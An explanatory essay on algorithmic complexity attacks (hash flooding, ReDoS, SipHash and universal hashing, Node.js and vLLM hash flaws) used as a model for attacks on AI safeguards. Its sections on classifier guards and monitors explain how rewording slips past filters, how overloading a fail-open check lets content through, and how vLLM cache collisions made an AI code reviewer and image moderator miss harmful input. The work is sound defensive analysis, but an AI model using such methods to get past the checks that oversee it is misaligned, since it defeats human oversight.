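# Algorithmic complexity attacks as a model for attacks on AI safeguards

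## Why a system that works in normal use can fail on chosen inputs

An algorithmic complexity attack disables a computer program by feeding it the inputs on which it runs slowest. The attacker does not have to break in, because the program accepts these inputs as valid and runs as written. A small amount of such data can keep it busy for minutes or hours. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, presented this as a new class of attack and demonstrated it on hash tables, a common way of storing data. The same weakness can do damage without an attacker, as in the 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare.

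Companies that run AI models now use automatic checks to try to stop harmful requests, answers and actions. Like the programs targeted by algorithmic complexity attacks, these checks face people who choose inputs to beat them, so the older attacks are a partial model for the newer ones. The older attacks mostly made programs too slow, whereas the usual fear about an AI filter is that it will finish on time but give the wrong answer.

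### Average case and worst case

Programmers measure running time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The average case is the number of steps on typical inputs of a given size. The worst case is the highest number of steps that any input of that size can produce, and an input that produces it is a worst-case input.

A hash table shows how much a system's performance on ordinary inputs can differ from its performance on chosen ones. The table stores items in numbered slots and uses a short calculation, the hash function, to choose the slot for each item. Ordinary items spread out over the slots, so adding one means checking a slot that holds few or no others. Each insertion takes a roughly constant number of steps, and 100,000 insertions take about 100,000 steps.

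Now suppose all 100,000 items land in the same slot. Before adding an item, the program has to check that it is not already there by comparing it with everything in the slot. The second item needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the last needs 99,999. The total is 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion comparisons. A machine that does 100 million steps a second would finish the ordinary batch in a thousandth of a second and the bad batch in 50 seconds, although both hold the same number of items and can be the same size in bytes.

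The amplification factor is the work caused by a chosen input divided by the work caused by an ordinary input of similar size. Here it is about 50,000. Doubling the number of items doubles the work for the ordinary input and quadruples it for the chosen one, so the factor also doubles.

Programmers knew about this worst case long before 2003 and used hash tables anyway, because it seemed too unlikely to matter. With *b* slots and *n* random items, the probability that all the items land in the same slot is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1), because the first item can go anywhere and each of the others must land in the same slot as the first. For 1,000 slots and ten items, that is one chance in 10^27. A tester who had tried a million random sets of ten items every second since the Big Bang would most likely never have seen it.

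Testing on real traffic has the same limitation. If a million ordinary requests all run quickly, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such requests are slow. But an attacker's requests do not come from the same population, so the test puts no limit on how slow they can be.

How rarely an input occurs by chance also has little to do with how hard it is to make deliberately. A simple binary tree places each new item to the left or right of earlier ones according to whether it is smaller or larger. Items in random order give a shallow tree that a program can search quickly. Items in ascending order give one long chain, and the work of building it grows with the square of their number. Twenty items in random order have about one chance in 2.4 quintillion of being in ascending order, but anyone can sort a list. Because people sort lists for ordinary reasons, this worst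 case tends to turn up in testing, unlike a set of items that all share one hash value. Finding such colliding items takes some computing, but an attacker can do it in advance. Crosby and Wallach needed only half an hour of searching on a desktop computer to find what they needed to build about 97,000 of them.

The programming guideline *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* recommends choosing algorithms for their worst-case behaviour as well as their average behaviour. This advice applies mainly to programs that strangers can reach, because a worst case that nobody has a motive to look for may well stay as rare as calculated.

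### What the attacker needs

Crosby and Wallach list three conditions for an attack on a hash table. The attacker must know the hash function, and the function must be deterministic, meaning the same item always gets the same result. The attacker must be able to predict or supply everything that goes into the function. Enough of the chosen items must reach the victim to slow it down.

Keeping the code secret is a poor way to stop an attacker from predicting which items will collide. Crosby and Wallach tell defenders to assume that the attacker has the source code. A defender can still hide a random number that the program picks when it starts and mixes into every calculation. Outsiders then can't work out which items will collide, even if they have the code.

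The second condition often fails by luck. A program that watches network connections may hash 96 bits of address information from each packet. An attacker could in principle choose all 96, but the packet has to travel past the watching program, and the attacker's own internet provider may reject forged sender addresses, so the attacker may be able to choose only 48. Crosby and Wallach warned that this accidental protection disappears when circumstances change, for instance when the internet moves to longer addresses.

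A limit counters an attack by restricting volume. The Apache web server had a step whose processing time grew with the square of the number of header fields in a request, and after an attack on it Apache capped the number at 100. The time still grows with the square, but at 100 fields it is too short to notice. Caps do not always work this well. The security researcher Florian Weimer told Crosby and Wallach of a flaw in Linux that let 400 packets a second overload a four-processor server, even though the affected table had a size limit.

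### The checks around an AI model

A language model takes in text and produces text, and in many products it can also use tools to run code, search the web or edit files. A safeguard is any check placed around the model to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents has separate slots for checks on the user's request, the final answer and the model's use of tools.

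The most common type of check is a classifier guard, a second and usually smaller model that scores the request or the answer and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Some guards read the main model's internal activations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends these guards as an additional layer because they are often harder to get around than a filter that checks only text.

Any choice of threshold involves a tradeoff. In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described setting the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 with a wide "safety margin", so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff.

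A monitor watches activity and raises an alarm or stops an action, either at once or afterwards. OpenAI runs monitors whenever its model GPT-6 Astra uses tools for customers, to detect cases where the model itself acts against its instructions or restrictions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, states that this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost".

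A cascade saves compute by running a quick check on all traffic and sending only the suspicious cases to a check that takes more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which ruled out most of the image with a quick test and did most of its computation on the rest. Suppose the first check takes 1 unit of compute, the second takes 100, and 2% of requests go on to the second. The average request then takes 3 units. A request that always goes on to the second check takes 101, about 34 times the average.

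So a cascade also has an average case and a worst case, but the gap between them is much smaller than the hash table's and, given the compute each check uses here, has an upper limit. Designers can also fix the total compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a design that forwards a set percentage of traffic to a second check, choosing the cases where the first check's result is least certain. When uncertain cases are unusually common, some of them don't get a second check.

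A rate limit is the simplest of these safeguards. It caps how many requests one user can make in a given time, regardless of what the requests contain, and it usually runs before everything else.

### Overload and missed detection

A check can fail through overload, when it takes too long or uses too many resources to do its job, or through missed detection, when it finishes normally but passes something harmful.

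Nearly all the classical attacks on record cause overload. A hash table under attack still returns correct answers, but hours late. With AI filters, most of the worry is about missed detections, which Anthropic calls false negatives when writing about its biology classifiers. For example, a person may reword a forbidden request until the classifier lets it through, which doesn't slow the system down.

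Good average behaviour does not protect against either failure. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) expresses this in a formula for missed detection. Let α be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the check, and λ the least harm that such an output does. The expected harm per use is at least α × σ × λ, which does not include the check's error rate on ordinary traffic.

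Suppose that a filter misses one harmful output per million ordinary uses, that one use in 10,000 is adversarial, and that half of the adversarial uses succeed. Adversaries then account for 50 misses per million uses, and everyone else accounts for one. The formula does not give the value of σ, so somebody has to measure it by attacking the system.

AI companies have started to publish measurements of both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts from past conversations that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns of ordinary use would break the company's policy on harassment. It also reports a test against adaptive attackers, who see each answer before choosing the next input. The scoring is deliberately strict. An attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them, as OpenAI explains in its later report on GPT-6 Astra.

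If each attack attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one. OpenAI ran both the forecast for ordinary use and the test under attack on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so neither result gives the failure rate of the whole system. The results do show that a low forecast failure rate in ordinary use is only weak evidence of how well the model resists attack.

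One difference between the two kinds of attack is how to recognise a failure. A computer can find a slow input by timing millions of candidates and keeping the slowest. To find a missed detection, a person or program has to judge whether the output was harmful, and that judgement can be wrong too.

The three conditions also change for AI filters. An attacker often lacks the filter's code but can learn about it from its answers, and usually has great freedom over the wording of a request. Volume matters differently because overload requires enough bad inputs to add up, whereas a single missed detection may be all the attacker wants. A rate limit that prevents overload may therefore still allow enough tries to find one gap.

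The largest difference may be in what a repair can achieve. Some data structures, such as self-balancing trees, guarantee a limit on running time for every input, and switching to one removes the problem. Amer and colleagues prove that there is no equally general repair for filters that judge the meaning or effect of an output. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists only when some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for a policy such as "no programs that would carry out a harmful action".

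This theorem has limited implications for real models. They have a maximum output length, and for any fixed length a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general procedure builds it. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate in practice, and it doesn't rule out exact protection by other means. A monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can perfectly enforce a ban on a listed set of actions, because it checks each attempted action instead of predicting actions from text. That is closer to the kind of guarantee that the balanced tree gives.

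### When a check cannot finish

Overload can also cause missed detections, depending on what the system does with traffic when a check cannot finish. The system's builders may decide this in advance or forget to. A system that fails open lets the traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks it. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "failing open" more broadly, for any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available states.

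If a check fails open, meaning that it lets inputs through when it can't finish, an attacker can get past it by slowing it down. When Crosby and Wallach's attack overloaded Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders, packets went by without inspection. They noted that this would help someone planning a second attack. An AI filter that releases the answer when it times out would have the same flaw, even if its classifier were correct on every input it finished checking.

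Failing closed prevents that attack, but it lets anyone who can overload the check cut off everyone who depends on it. For a chatbot, that might mean an hour of error messages. If a monitor has to approve each step of an automated system in a hospital or power plant, blocking everything could be dangerous, so the designers would need another option, such as a slower backup check or a person on call.

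## Hash flooding, 2003 to the present

Hash flooding is the attack on hash tables described above, in which many keys land in the same slot. A sound defence existed before anyone published the attack, but the flaw has kept returning, as recently as March 2026. In several cases, it came back when someone tried to make a program faster.

### How colliding keys turn a table into a list

A hash table stores pairs of a key, such as the name of a field in a web form, and a value, such as what the user typed there. To store a pair, the program runs the key through a hash function, which typically gives a 32-bit number, one of about 4.3 billion. It divides that number by the number of slots in the table and uses the remainder to choose the slot. With 1,000 slots, a key whose hash value is 5,234 goes into slot 234. Keys that share a slot form a list.

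When the table fills up, the program adds slots and redistributes the keys. This can separate keys that share a slot but have different hash values. Hash values 5,234 and 8,234 both lead to slot 234 out of 1,000, but with 2,000 slots they lead to 1,234 and 234. Keys with identical full hash values are the most useful to an attacker because they share a slot in a table of any size.

As before, *n* colliding keys need *n*(*n*−1)/2 comparisons. In *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet give the example of a 2 MB web request holding 200,000 colliding keys of ten bytes each, which would need about 20 billion comparisons. (Their slides have 40 billion, which is *n*² without the halving.) They estimate that processing the request would take ten seconds or more on a 2 GHz machine, which is about right for 20 billion comparisons at one per clock cycle. Real programs usually take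 longer because a comparison can mean waiting for data from memory. The same number of ordinary keys would need a few hundred thousand steps.

### The Perl experiment

Crosby and Wallach tried this on Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables. In a half-hour search on a 450 MHz Pentium II, they found 46 short strings that they could join in threes, in any order, and still get the same hash value. This gave them 46³, or 97,336, colliding strings of 24 letters each.

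Crosby and Wallach tested two versions of Perl that had different hash functions. They made a file of about 90,000 colliding strings for each version and loaded both files into both versions. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, or about an hour and 48 minutes, on the file made for it and less than 2 seconds on the other. Perl 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds on its own file and less than 2 seconds on the other. Each version was more than 3,000 times slower on the file made for it, so the number and length of the strings cannot explain the delay.

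The attack had a smaller effect on Squid, a program that keeps copies of popular web pages. Squid took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones, a 38% slowdown that Crosby and Wallach conceded was no "smoking gun". Squid presumably spent most of its time on other work, which limited the effect of the slow table. Crosby and Wallach had more success against the intrusion detector Bro.

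### From a warning to a working attack on the web

Perl's developers added a random element to their hash function after 2003, and the standard version of Ruby did the same in 2008. Most other languages kept predictable functions. One likely reason is that Crosby and Wallach ran their Perl experiment by feeding strings straight into the language. They expected many Perl programs in use to store strangers' input in the same way, but didn't test this. They also reported that some designers avoided better hash functions because they feared slowing down their code.

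The warning remained in Perl's security manual, where Klink and Wälde, two researchers in Darmstadt, found it. They credit the manual's section on algorithmic complexity attacks in *Efficient Denial of Service Attacks on Web Application Platforms* (2011). They presented their work in Berlin on 28 December 2011 at the 28th Chaos Communication Congress (28C3), a large hacker conference.

They added a direct route to the hash table. When someone submits a web form, the server software commonly puts all the fields into a hash table before the website's own code runs. Anyone who can submit a form can therefore choose the keys, and one request can hold hundreds of thousands of them. Careful programming of the website itself gave no protection.

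Before the talk, Tews announced in *Crypto Talk at 28C3* requests that would take several minutes of processor time. On the day of the talk, the security company n.runs (2011), where Klink worked, published an advisory in which the measured times reached hours.

| Platform | Size of request | Processor time | Traffic that keeps one processor core busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP 5 | 8 MB | about 4 hours without a time limit | 70–100 kbit/s with a time limit |
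| ASP.NET | not stated | typically cut off at 90 seconds | 30 kbit/s |
| Java (Tomcat server) | 2 MB | 44 minutes | 6 kbit/s |
| Python (Plone framework) | 1 MB | 7 minutes | 20 kbit/s |
| Ruby (versions without randomisation) | 2 MB | 6 hours | 0.85 kbit/s |

The machines differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the amounts of traffic are tiny. n.runs estimated that an attacker with a gigabit connection could have kept about a million cores busy running Ruby.

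The PHP row also shows roughly how much a time limit helps. Without one, an attacker could keep a core busy by sending 8 MB every four hours, which is less than 5 kbit/s. With a limit of 30 or 60 seconds, the attacker has to send many smaller requests. These use less processor time per byte, because processing time grows with the square of the number of keys. The attacker then needs roughly 15 to 20 times as much traffic, which an ordinary home connection could still supply.

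### Limits on the number of keys

The software makers disagreed about where the fault lay. Ruby's developers changed the hash function. Oracle decided that Java itself needed no fix and planned to update only its Glassfish web server. Tomcat's developers capped the number of parameters per request at 10,000, and PHP's developers added a similar setting. CERT/CC's notice, *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011), recommended limiting processing time, request size and the number of parameters.

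n.runs thought that Tomcat's cap should be enough. With 10,000 colliding keys, a request causes about 50 million comparisons, 400 times fewer than with 200,000. But an attacker can send more requests. Twenty capped requests carry the same 200,000 keys and cause a billion comparisons between them, so for the same amount of data the cap reduces the damage by a factor of 20. Each key still costs about 5,000 comparisons on average.

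The greater weakness was that the caps covered only one route of attack. Schejbal (2011), in *n.runs-SA-2011.004*, a mailing-list reply sent a day after the advisory, pointed out that any code using such tables was a possible target, including code that reads JSON, a text format for exchanging data. Aumasson and colleagues confirmed this the next year on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Rails limited the total size of the field names in a form, which stopped their attack, but the attack worked when they sent the data as JSON instead.

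They conclude in their slides that "patchwork is not helping". Programs also use hash tables for page headers, session numbers, database indexes and much else, and a programmer who caps each of these separately will probably miss one.

### Stopping the search early

Daniel Bernstein, one of the three, anticipated hash flooding before 2003. His DNS cache, a program that stores which internet address belongs to which name, checks at most 100 entries in a slot's list before treating a name as not stored. Looking up even 200,000 colliding names would therefore take at most 20 million comparisons.

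This works for a cache because failing to find a stored name does little harm. The program queries another server and gets the answer a little later. A programming language can't do the same, because a program that can't find a customer's order it has saved is broken.

Crosby and Wallach thought Bernstein's design could be improved, because its hash function was still predictable. Someone who knew the function could fill the list that a particular name belonged to, making the cache drop that name. The attack would no longer overload the program, but it could still reduce the benefit of the cache.

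### Random seeds on weak functions

After 28C3, many projects adopted the defence mentioned earlier, a hidden random number called a seed. Standard Ruby and JRuby, its Java-based version, combined a seed with a hash function called MurmurHash2. Oracle's Java used the successor, MurmurHash3. Both functions are fast and spread ordinary keys evenly.

Within a year, Aumasson and colleagues had found sets of strings that collide under MurmurHash with any seed. Changing the seed changes the strings' hash value, but they all still hash to the same value. An attacker could therefore prepare one set of strings and use it against every server that used MurmurHash, without learning the seed. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Ruby on Rails and Java, and found that Google's CityHash64 had the same weakness.

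Python's new function failed in a different way. In the abstract of their December 2012 talk, the same three researchers, listed as djb, Aumasson and Boßlet (2012), reported that an attacker could easily recover its 128-bit secret seed. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible seeds of that length, too many to try one by one, but that doesn't protect a function if an attacker can calculate the seed or do without it.

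### Universal hashing

Crosby and Wallach had recommended a better method, universal hashing, in 2003. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had introduced it in 1979. The programmer writes a family of hash functions, and the program picks one at random when it starts. The family is built so that any two different keys collide under only a small fraction of its functions.

In Carter and Wegman's construction, the program splits a key into numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₘ. At the start it has chosen random secret numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and *c*. For a large prime *p*, the hash value is

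*h*(*x*) = (*c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*x*ₘ) mod *p*,

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*.

An attacker picks two keys *x* and *y* of the same length that differ in their first number. The keys collide only if *a*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) plus the corresponding terms for the other positions is divisible by *p*. Whatever the other secret numbers are, exactly one of the *p* possible values of *a*₁ satisfies this condition. The chance of a collision is therefore 1/*p*, whichever two keys the attacker picks.

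The program still has to reduce the hash value to a slot number, which raises the chance that two keys share a slot to about one in the number of slots. With 200,000 slots and 200,000 keys, there are about 20 billion pairs of keys, each with about one chance in 200,000 of sharing a slot, so we should expect around 100,000 comparisons between colliding keys. Without the secret numbers, a well-chosen set of the same size caused 20 billion comparisons.

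This bound is proven to hold however much computing power the attacker has, but it assumes that the attacker chooses the keys without learning anything about the secret numbers. The formula is a simple sum, so someone who saw enough hash values could solve for the secret numbers. Even without seeing any hash values, an attacker who can tell from the program's behaviour which keys collided can use that to choose the next keys.

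The slowdown was modest. On short keys, with more data in use than the processor's fast memory could hold, a universal hash processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for about the simplest hash function possible. Two Perl test scripts ran within 10% of their normal speed. Crosby and Wallach concluded that programmers had "no excuse" for not using universal hash functions, or at least measuring their performance.

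They also explained why a standard cryptographic hash such as MD5 or SHA-1 is not enough. Designers built these functions so that nobody could find two inputs with the same full output, which is 128 or 160 bits long. A hash table uses only enough of the output to choose a slot, and an attacker can find inputs that match on that part by trial and error. For a table with about half a million slots, the old Pentium II found five such inputs a second. Adding a secret key to the function solves the problem, because the attacker can no longer run the trials on their own computer.

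### SipHash

Secure keyed functions were slow on short inputs, which hindered their use in hash tables, where most keys are short. The strings that Ruby on Rails hashes reportedly average less than ten bytes. In *SipHash*, Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) proposed a secure keyed function designed to be fast on short inputs. It takes a 128-bit secret key and a string and produces a 64-bit number. On one AMD processor, hashing a 16-byte string took 140 clock cycles.

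SipHash is meant to be a pseudorandom function. Without the secret key, nobody should be able to tell its outputs from random numbers, even after choosing many inputs one at a time and seeing the output for each. An attacker looking for colliding strings should therefore do no better than chance. Guessing the key is also impractical, since a trillion trillion guesses would have about one chance in 340 trillion of including it.

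The guarantee is broader than universal hashing's because it covers attackers who see outputs and adapt. But its foundation is weaker, since nobody has proved that SipHash is pseudorandom, and confidence in it comes from failed attempts to break it.

The function scrambles its internal state in rounds of additions, rotations and bitwise operations, with two rounds for each eight bytes of input and four more at the end. Aumasson and Bernstein looked for statistical patterns left after a given number of rounds. They found many after three rounds, but none in samples of about a billion after four or more. They also published weakened versions with fewer rounds and invited others to break those first. A successful break would give some warning before the full version was in danger.

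SipHash's security depends on the key staying secret. The security claims don't cover an attacker who learns some bits of the key or the internal state. Aumasson and Bernstein also write that SipHash is "obviously" not collision-resistant, meaning that someone who has the key can find colliding strings. The key must also be unpredictable, and Donenfeld, in *SipHash*, the Linux kernel's guide to the function, tells programmers always to generate it from a cryptographically secure random source.

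By the end of 2012, Perl 5, Ruby, the new language Rust and the DNS company OpenDNS had adopted SipHash. It has resisted attacks far better than earlier seeded functions, and the later failures in this history all involve software that used something else or relied on a secret that attackers could learn or guess.

### Learning the secret from response times

A server doesn't normally send out its hash values, but its response times may reveal something about them. A key that collides takes slightly longer to insert than one that doesn't. For a long time this difference seemed too small to measure from outside, because it is only a few microseconds and internet delays vary by milliseconds.

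Fedor Indutny tested this on Node.js, which runs websites written in JavaScript and uses V8, the engine Google builds for its Chrome browser. An earlier post, *V8 hash seed timing attack*, noted that colliding keys could make insertion up to 20 times slower. Indutny had first described an attack that worked only from the same machine as the server, so he and the V8 team agreed not to fix the problem.

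A year later, Indutny's *HashWick V8 Vulnerability* described a way to magnify the differences enough to recover the seed without access to the server. The demonstration sent about 2 GB of data and took a couple of minutes. Indutny called the results "murky", so it is hard to know how well the attack would have worked against a busy, distant website. A per-user traffic limit would also have made it hard to send 2 GB.

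Indutny blamed two weaknesses, the short seed and the hash function. A laptop could check every possible seed, about a billion, in roughly a minute. At that speed, checking all 64-bit seeds would take over 30,000 years, and V8's developers had already moved to seeds of that length. For the hash function, Indutny recommended SipHash or something equally strong. A longer seed alone would not be very reassuring after what happened to Python's 128-bit seed.

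### Four times in Node.js

Node.js has had to deal with hash flooding at least four times, counting the original disclosure in 2011. The V8 team responded to that disclosure by adding a random seed, and warned in the description of the fix that it would not work for copies of V8 that started from a snapshot.

A snapshot is a saved copy of the engine's memory just after startup. Loading one takes less than 3 milliseconds, while starting from scratch took more than 200. But the snapshot includes hash tables already filled using a particular seed, so every copy of a Node.js release that ships with it has the same seed. Anyone can download the release and find the seed, so Node.js ran without snapshots.

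In 2015, someone reported that part of Node.js had become slower. The missing snapshot was the cause, but by then not everyone in the discussion knew why it was missing. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* recounts that people confused the hash seed with a different random value that was safe to use with snapshots, and the snapshot went back into the official releases. Nobody noticed the consequences until May 2017.

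The first repair removed the snapshot again, this time with an automatic test to catch the problem if it came back. The lasting repair, released in Node.js 8.3.0, keeps the snapshot but picks a new seed after loading it and reorganises the affected tables to match. Few tables needed this, and the extra time was insignificant.

The flaw returned in 2025. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) lists it as "HashDoS in V8", with high severity. The full text, posted to a security mailing list as *Node.js security updates for all active release lines, July 2025* (Solar Designer, 2025), explains that Node.js 24.0.0 introduced a version of V8 with a new hash function, rapidhash. An attacker could generate many collisions "even without knowing the hash-seed". According to *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026), a configuration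 gap had left rapidhash's constants fixed when they should have been random. Node.js temporarily returned to a seeded function and later adopted rapidhash with constants generated at startup.

The V8 team did not class this as a security vulnerability, which is understandable for a browser, where a malicious page can freeze its own tab and the user can close it. On a Node.js server, the same delay can hold up every other visitor. Node.js uses V8's code but faces different attackers, so a change that is reasonable in a browser can be dangerous on a server.

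Mate Marjanović, who had reported the 2025 flaw, then found another that was much older. For strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234", V8 based the hash on the number itself and used no seed. Cheung reports that about 2 MB of chosen data could hang a powerful MacBook for about half a minute. OSV's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the severity at a moderate 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attack does not work reliably on every server. Express, a popular framework for Node.js, accepts only 100 KB of such data by default. Unlike the caps on form fields, a limit on the whole request applies to every program that reads it.

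V8's developers could not simply switch these strings to SipHash, because V8 also uses the stored hash to recover the number quickly without rereading the string, and a function like SipHash can't be reversed. Cheung and colleagues needed a function that outsiders could not predict but that anyone with the secret could reverse quickly.

They measured candidates by flipping one bit of the input and counting how often each bit of the output changed. On their scale, 0 means each output bit changes half the time, which is ideal, and 1,000 means no mixing. The old method scored 1,000, and so did a simple proposal to combine the number with a secret. A design with two rounds of scrambling averaged 7.92 over 50 sets of random secrets, with a worst score of 40.37. Adding a third round cut the average to 0.50 and the worst score to 1.68. Four standard speed tests showed no meaningful slowdown, and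 Node.js released the fix in March 2026 for all the versions it then supported.

Cheung acknowledges that good mixing is necessary for security but doesn't prove it, and that the design assumes attackers cannot see any hash values. The design also assumes that network delays and other noise usually make timing attacks impractical. Indutny's experiment on the same engine is a reason for some caution about the timing assumption, although it needed far more traffic than many servers would accept. The repair therefore depends partly on server operators limiting the size and frequency of requests.

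### Predictable hashes in vLLM

Hash collisions have also caused wrong answers, rather than slow ones, in vLLM, open-source software for running language models. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as the instructions a company puts before every customer's question. vLLM stores the model's intermediate results for that text and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. To find the stored results, it splits each prompt into blocks and computes a hash of each block together with everything before it.

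An ordinary hash table stores the keys and compares them, so it still gives correct results when their hashes collide. vLLM relied on the hash alone, so if two different texts had the same hash, the model would continue from stored results for the wrong text.

vLLM computed these hashes with Python's built-in function. A change in Python 3.12 made one of the values that went into them predictable, as OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) explains. The advisory rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. It estimates that with 50,000 messages in the cache, a collision would happen by chance about once in a trillion requests.

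The chance of an accidental collision was again a poor guide to how hard it is to cause one deliberately. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) deliberately found collisions in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of about $0.05 each. In one of their tests, an AI code reviewer stopped reporting a malicious software package that it had reported before. In another, an AI image moderator passed a picture that it should have blocked. Both were missed detections that did not involve the classifier's judgement, because the model never processed the harmful content.

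Wu and colleagues ran the tests on their own installation and assumed that the attacker could send unlimited requests. The attacks on text also required knowing part of the target's prompt, which makes them harder in practice, though many companies' standard instructions are public or have leaked.

vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the predictable value by starting the hashes from a random number that changes each time the software runs. Wu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then need about a trillion messages to produce a collision, at a cost of around $88 million. Where several servers share a cache, they all have to share the secret number as well.

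Another repair is to use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that needs no secret. Its output is 256 bits long, and finding any two inputs that collide would take about 2^128 computations. Crosby and Wallach's objection to unkeyed cryptographic hashes doesn't apply here, because vLLM uses the whole output and not just a slot number. The forum proposal *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache* measured the hashing time for a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Hashing took 3.64 milliseconds instead of 0.83, which is very little compared with the time the model needs.

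vLLM first offered SHA-256 as an option. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it has been the default since version 0.11. Users can still choose a faster, non-cryptographic function, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between customers.

Even a strong hash cannot distinguish inputs that differ only in information that was not hashed. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-43* (2025) describes such a flaw in how vLLM identified images. vLLM hashed the pixels but not the width and height, so an image of 30 by 100 pixels could match one of 100 by 30 with the same sequence of pixels. SHA-256 would also have given the two images the same hash. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw.

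The cache also leaks information through response times. A prompt whose beginning is already cached gets a faster answer, so an outsider can test whether someone else has recently sent a particular text. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) reports that when the shared beginning was eight tokens long, response times separated cached from uncached prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better hash function can't prevent this, because the cache is working as intended. To prevent the leak, vLLM lets each customer or group add its own value to the hash, so that only requests with the same value share stored results.

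## Regular expressions and the Cloudflare outage of 2019

Hash flooding requires a set of keys that would almost never occur together by chance. Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search and check text, can be slow even on ordinary text. In July 2019, one such pattern disabled most of Cloudflare's service for 27 minutes, although nobody had attacked the company.

A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of texts. For example, `a+` matches one or more letters *a*, and `.*` matches any run of characters, including none. Websites use regular expressions to check email addresses, and security filters use them to recognise malicious requests. A regex engine is the software that compares a text with a pattern. In regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS, an attacker sends text that makes the engine try an enormous number of ways to match.

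### Trying every way to match

Many programming languages have regular expression engines that backtrack. When a pattern allows several choices, the engine tries one and, if it fails, goes back and tries the next. *Freezing the Web* (Staicu and Pradel, 2018) illustrates the danger with the pattern `(a+)+b`, which matches one or more groups of one or more *a*'s, followed by a *b*.

On the text *aaab*, the engine puts all three *a*'s in one group, finds the *b* and finishes on its first attempt. The text *aaa* cannot match, but the engine finds this out only after looking for a *b* seven times:

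1. After the group *aaa*, it reaches the end of the text.
2. After the groups *aa* and *a*, it reaches the end again.
3. After *aa* alone, the next letter is an *a*.
4. After *a* and *aa*, it reaches the end.
5. After *a*, *a* and *a*, it reaches the end.
6. After *a* and *a*, the next letter is an *a*.
7. After a single *a*, the next letter is an *a*.

The grouping doesn't affect the answer, but the engine tries every grouping anyway. Between any two neighbouring letters, a new group either starts or doesn't, so there are 2^(*k*−1) ways to group the first *k* letters. Adding these up for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives 2^*n* − 1 attempts for a text of *n* letters, which means each extra letter roughly doubles the work.

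| Number of *a*'s | Attempts to find a *b* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 35 | about 34 billion |

These counts cover only attempts that begin at the first letter. An engine that looks for the pattern anywhere in the text starts again from the second letter, then the third, and so on, which about doubles the total. Staicu and Pradel measured about 15 seconds for 30 letters in Node.js and more than 8 minutes for 35. That fits the table, since five more letters mean 32 times as many attempts, and 32 times 15 seconds is 8 minutes.

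Most slow patterns are less extreme. In *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice*, Davis, Coghlan and colleagues (2018) found one in Python's standard library that matched spaces, an optional # sign, more spaces and the end of the line. If a line has *n* spaces and then a letter, the engine tries every way of dividing the spaces between the two parts of the pattern that match them. Davis and colleagues count *n* + (1 + 2 + … + *n*) steps, or about 500,000 for 1,000 spaces. The work grows with the square of the number of spaces, as it does with the number of colliding keys.

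In both examples, the text that causes the slowdown almost matches the pattern. A mailing-list post quoted in Coding Horror's *Regex Performance* points out that programmers usually encounter this problem through innocent mistakes in the input rather than attacks. Someone who tests a pattern only on text it should accept may never see the problem.

### Reading the text once

Ken Thompson published a method in 1968 that avoids the problem. It follows all the choices at the same time by keeping a list of every place in the pattern that the match could have reached so far.

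For `(a+)+b`, the engine tracks only three places in the pattern: the start, the point after an *a*, and the point after the *b*. The first *a* moves the engine from the start to the second place, and every further *a* leaves it there. The engine does not track how the letters might be grouped, because the grouping does not affect what can come next. If the text ends before a *b*, there is no match. The engine takes one step per letter, so a text of 35 letters takes 35 steps.

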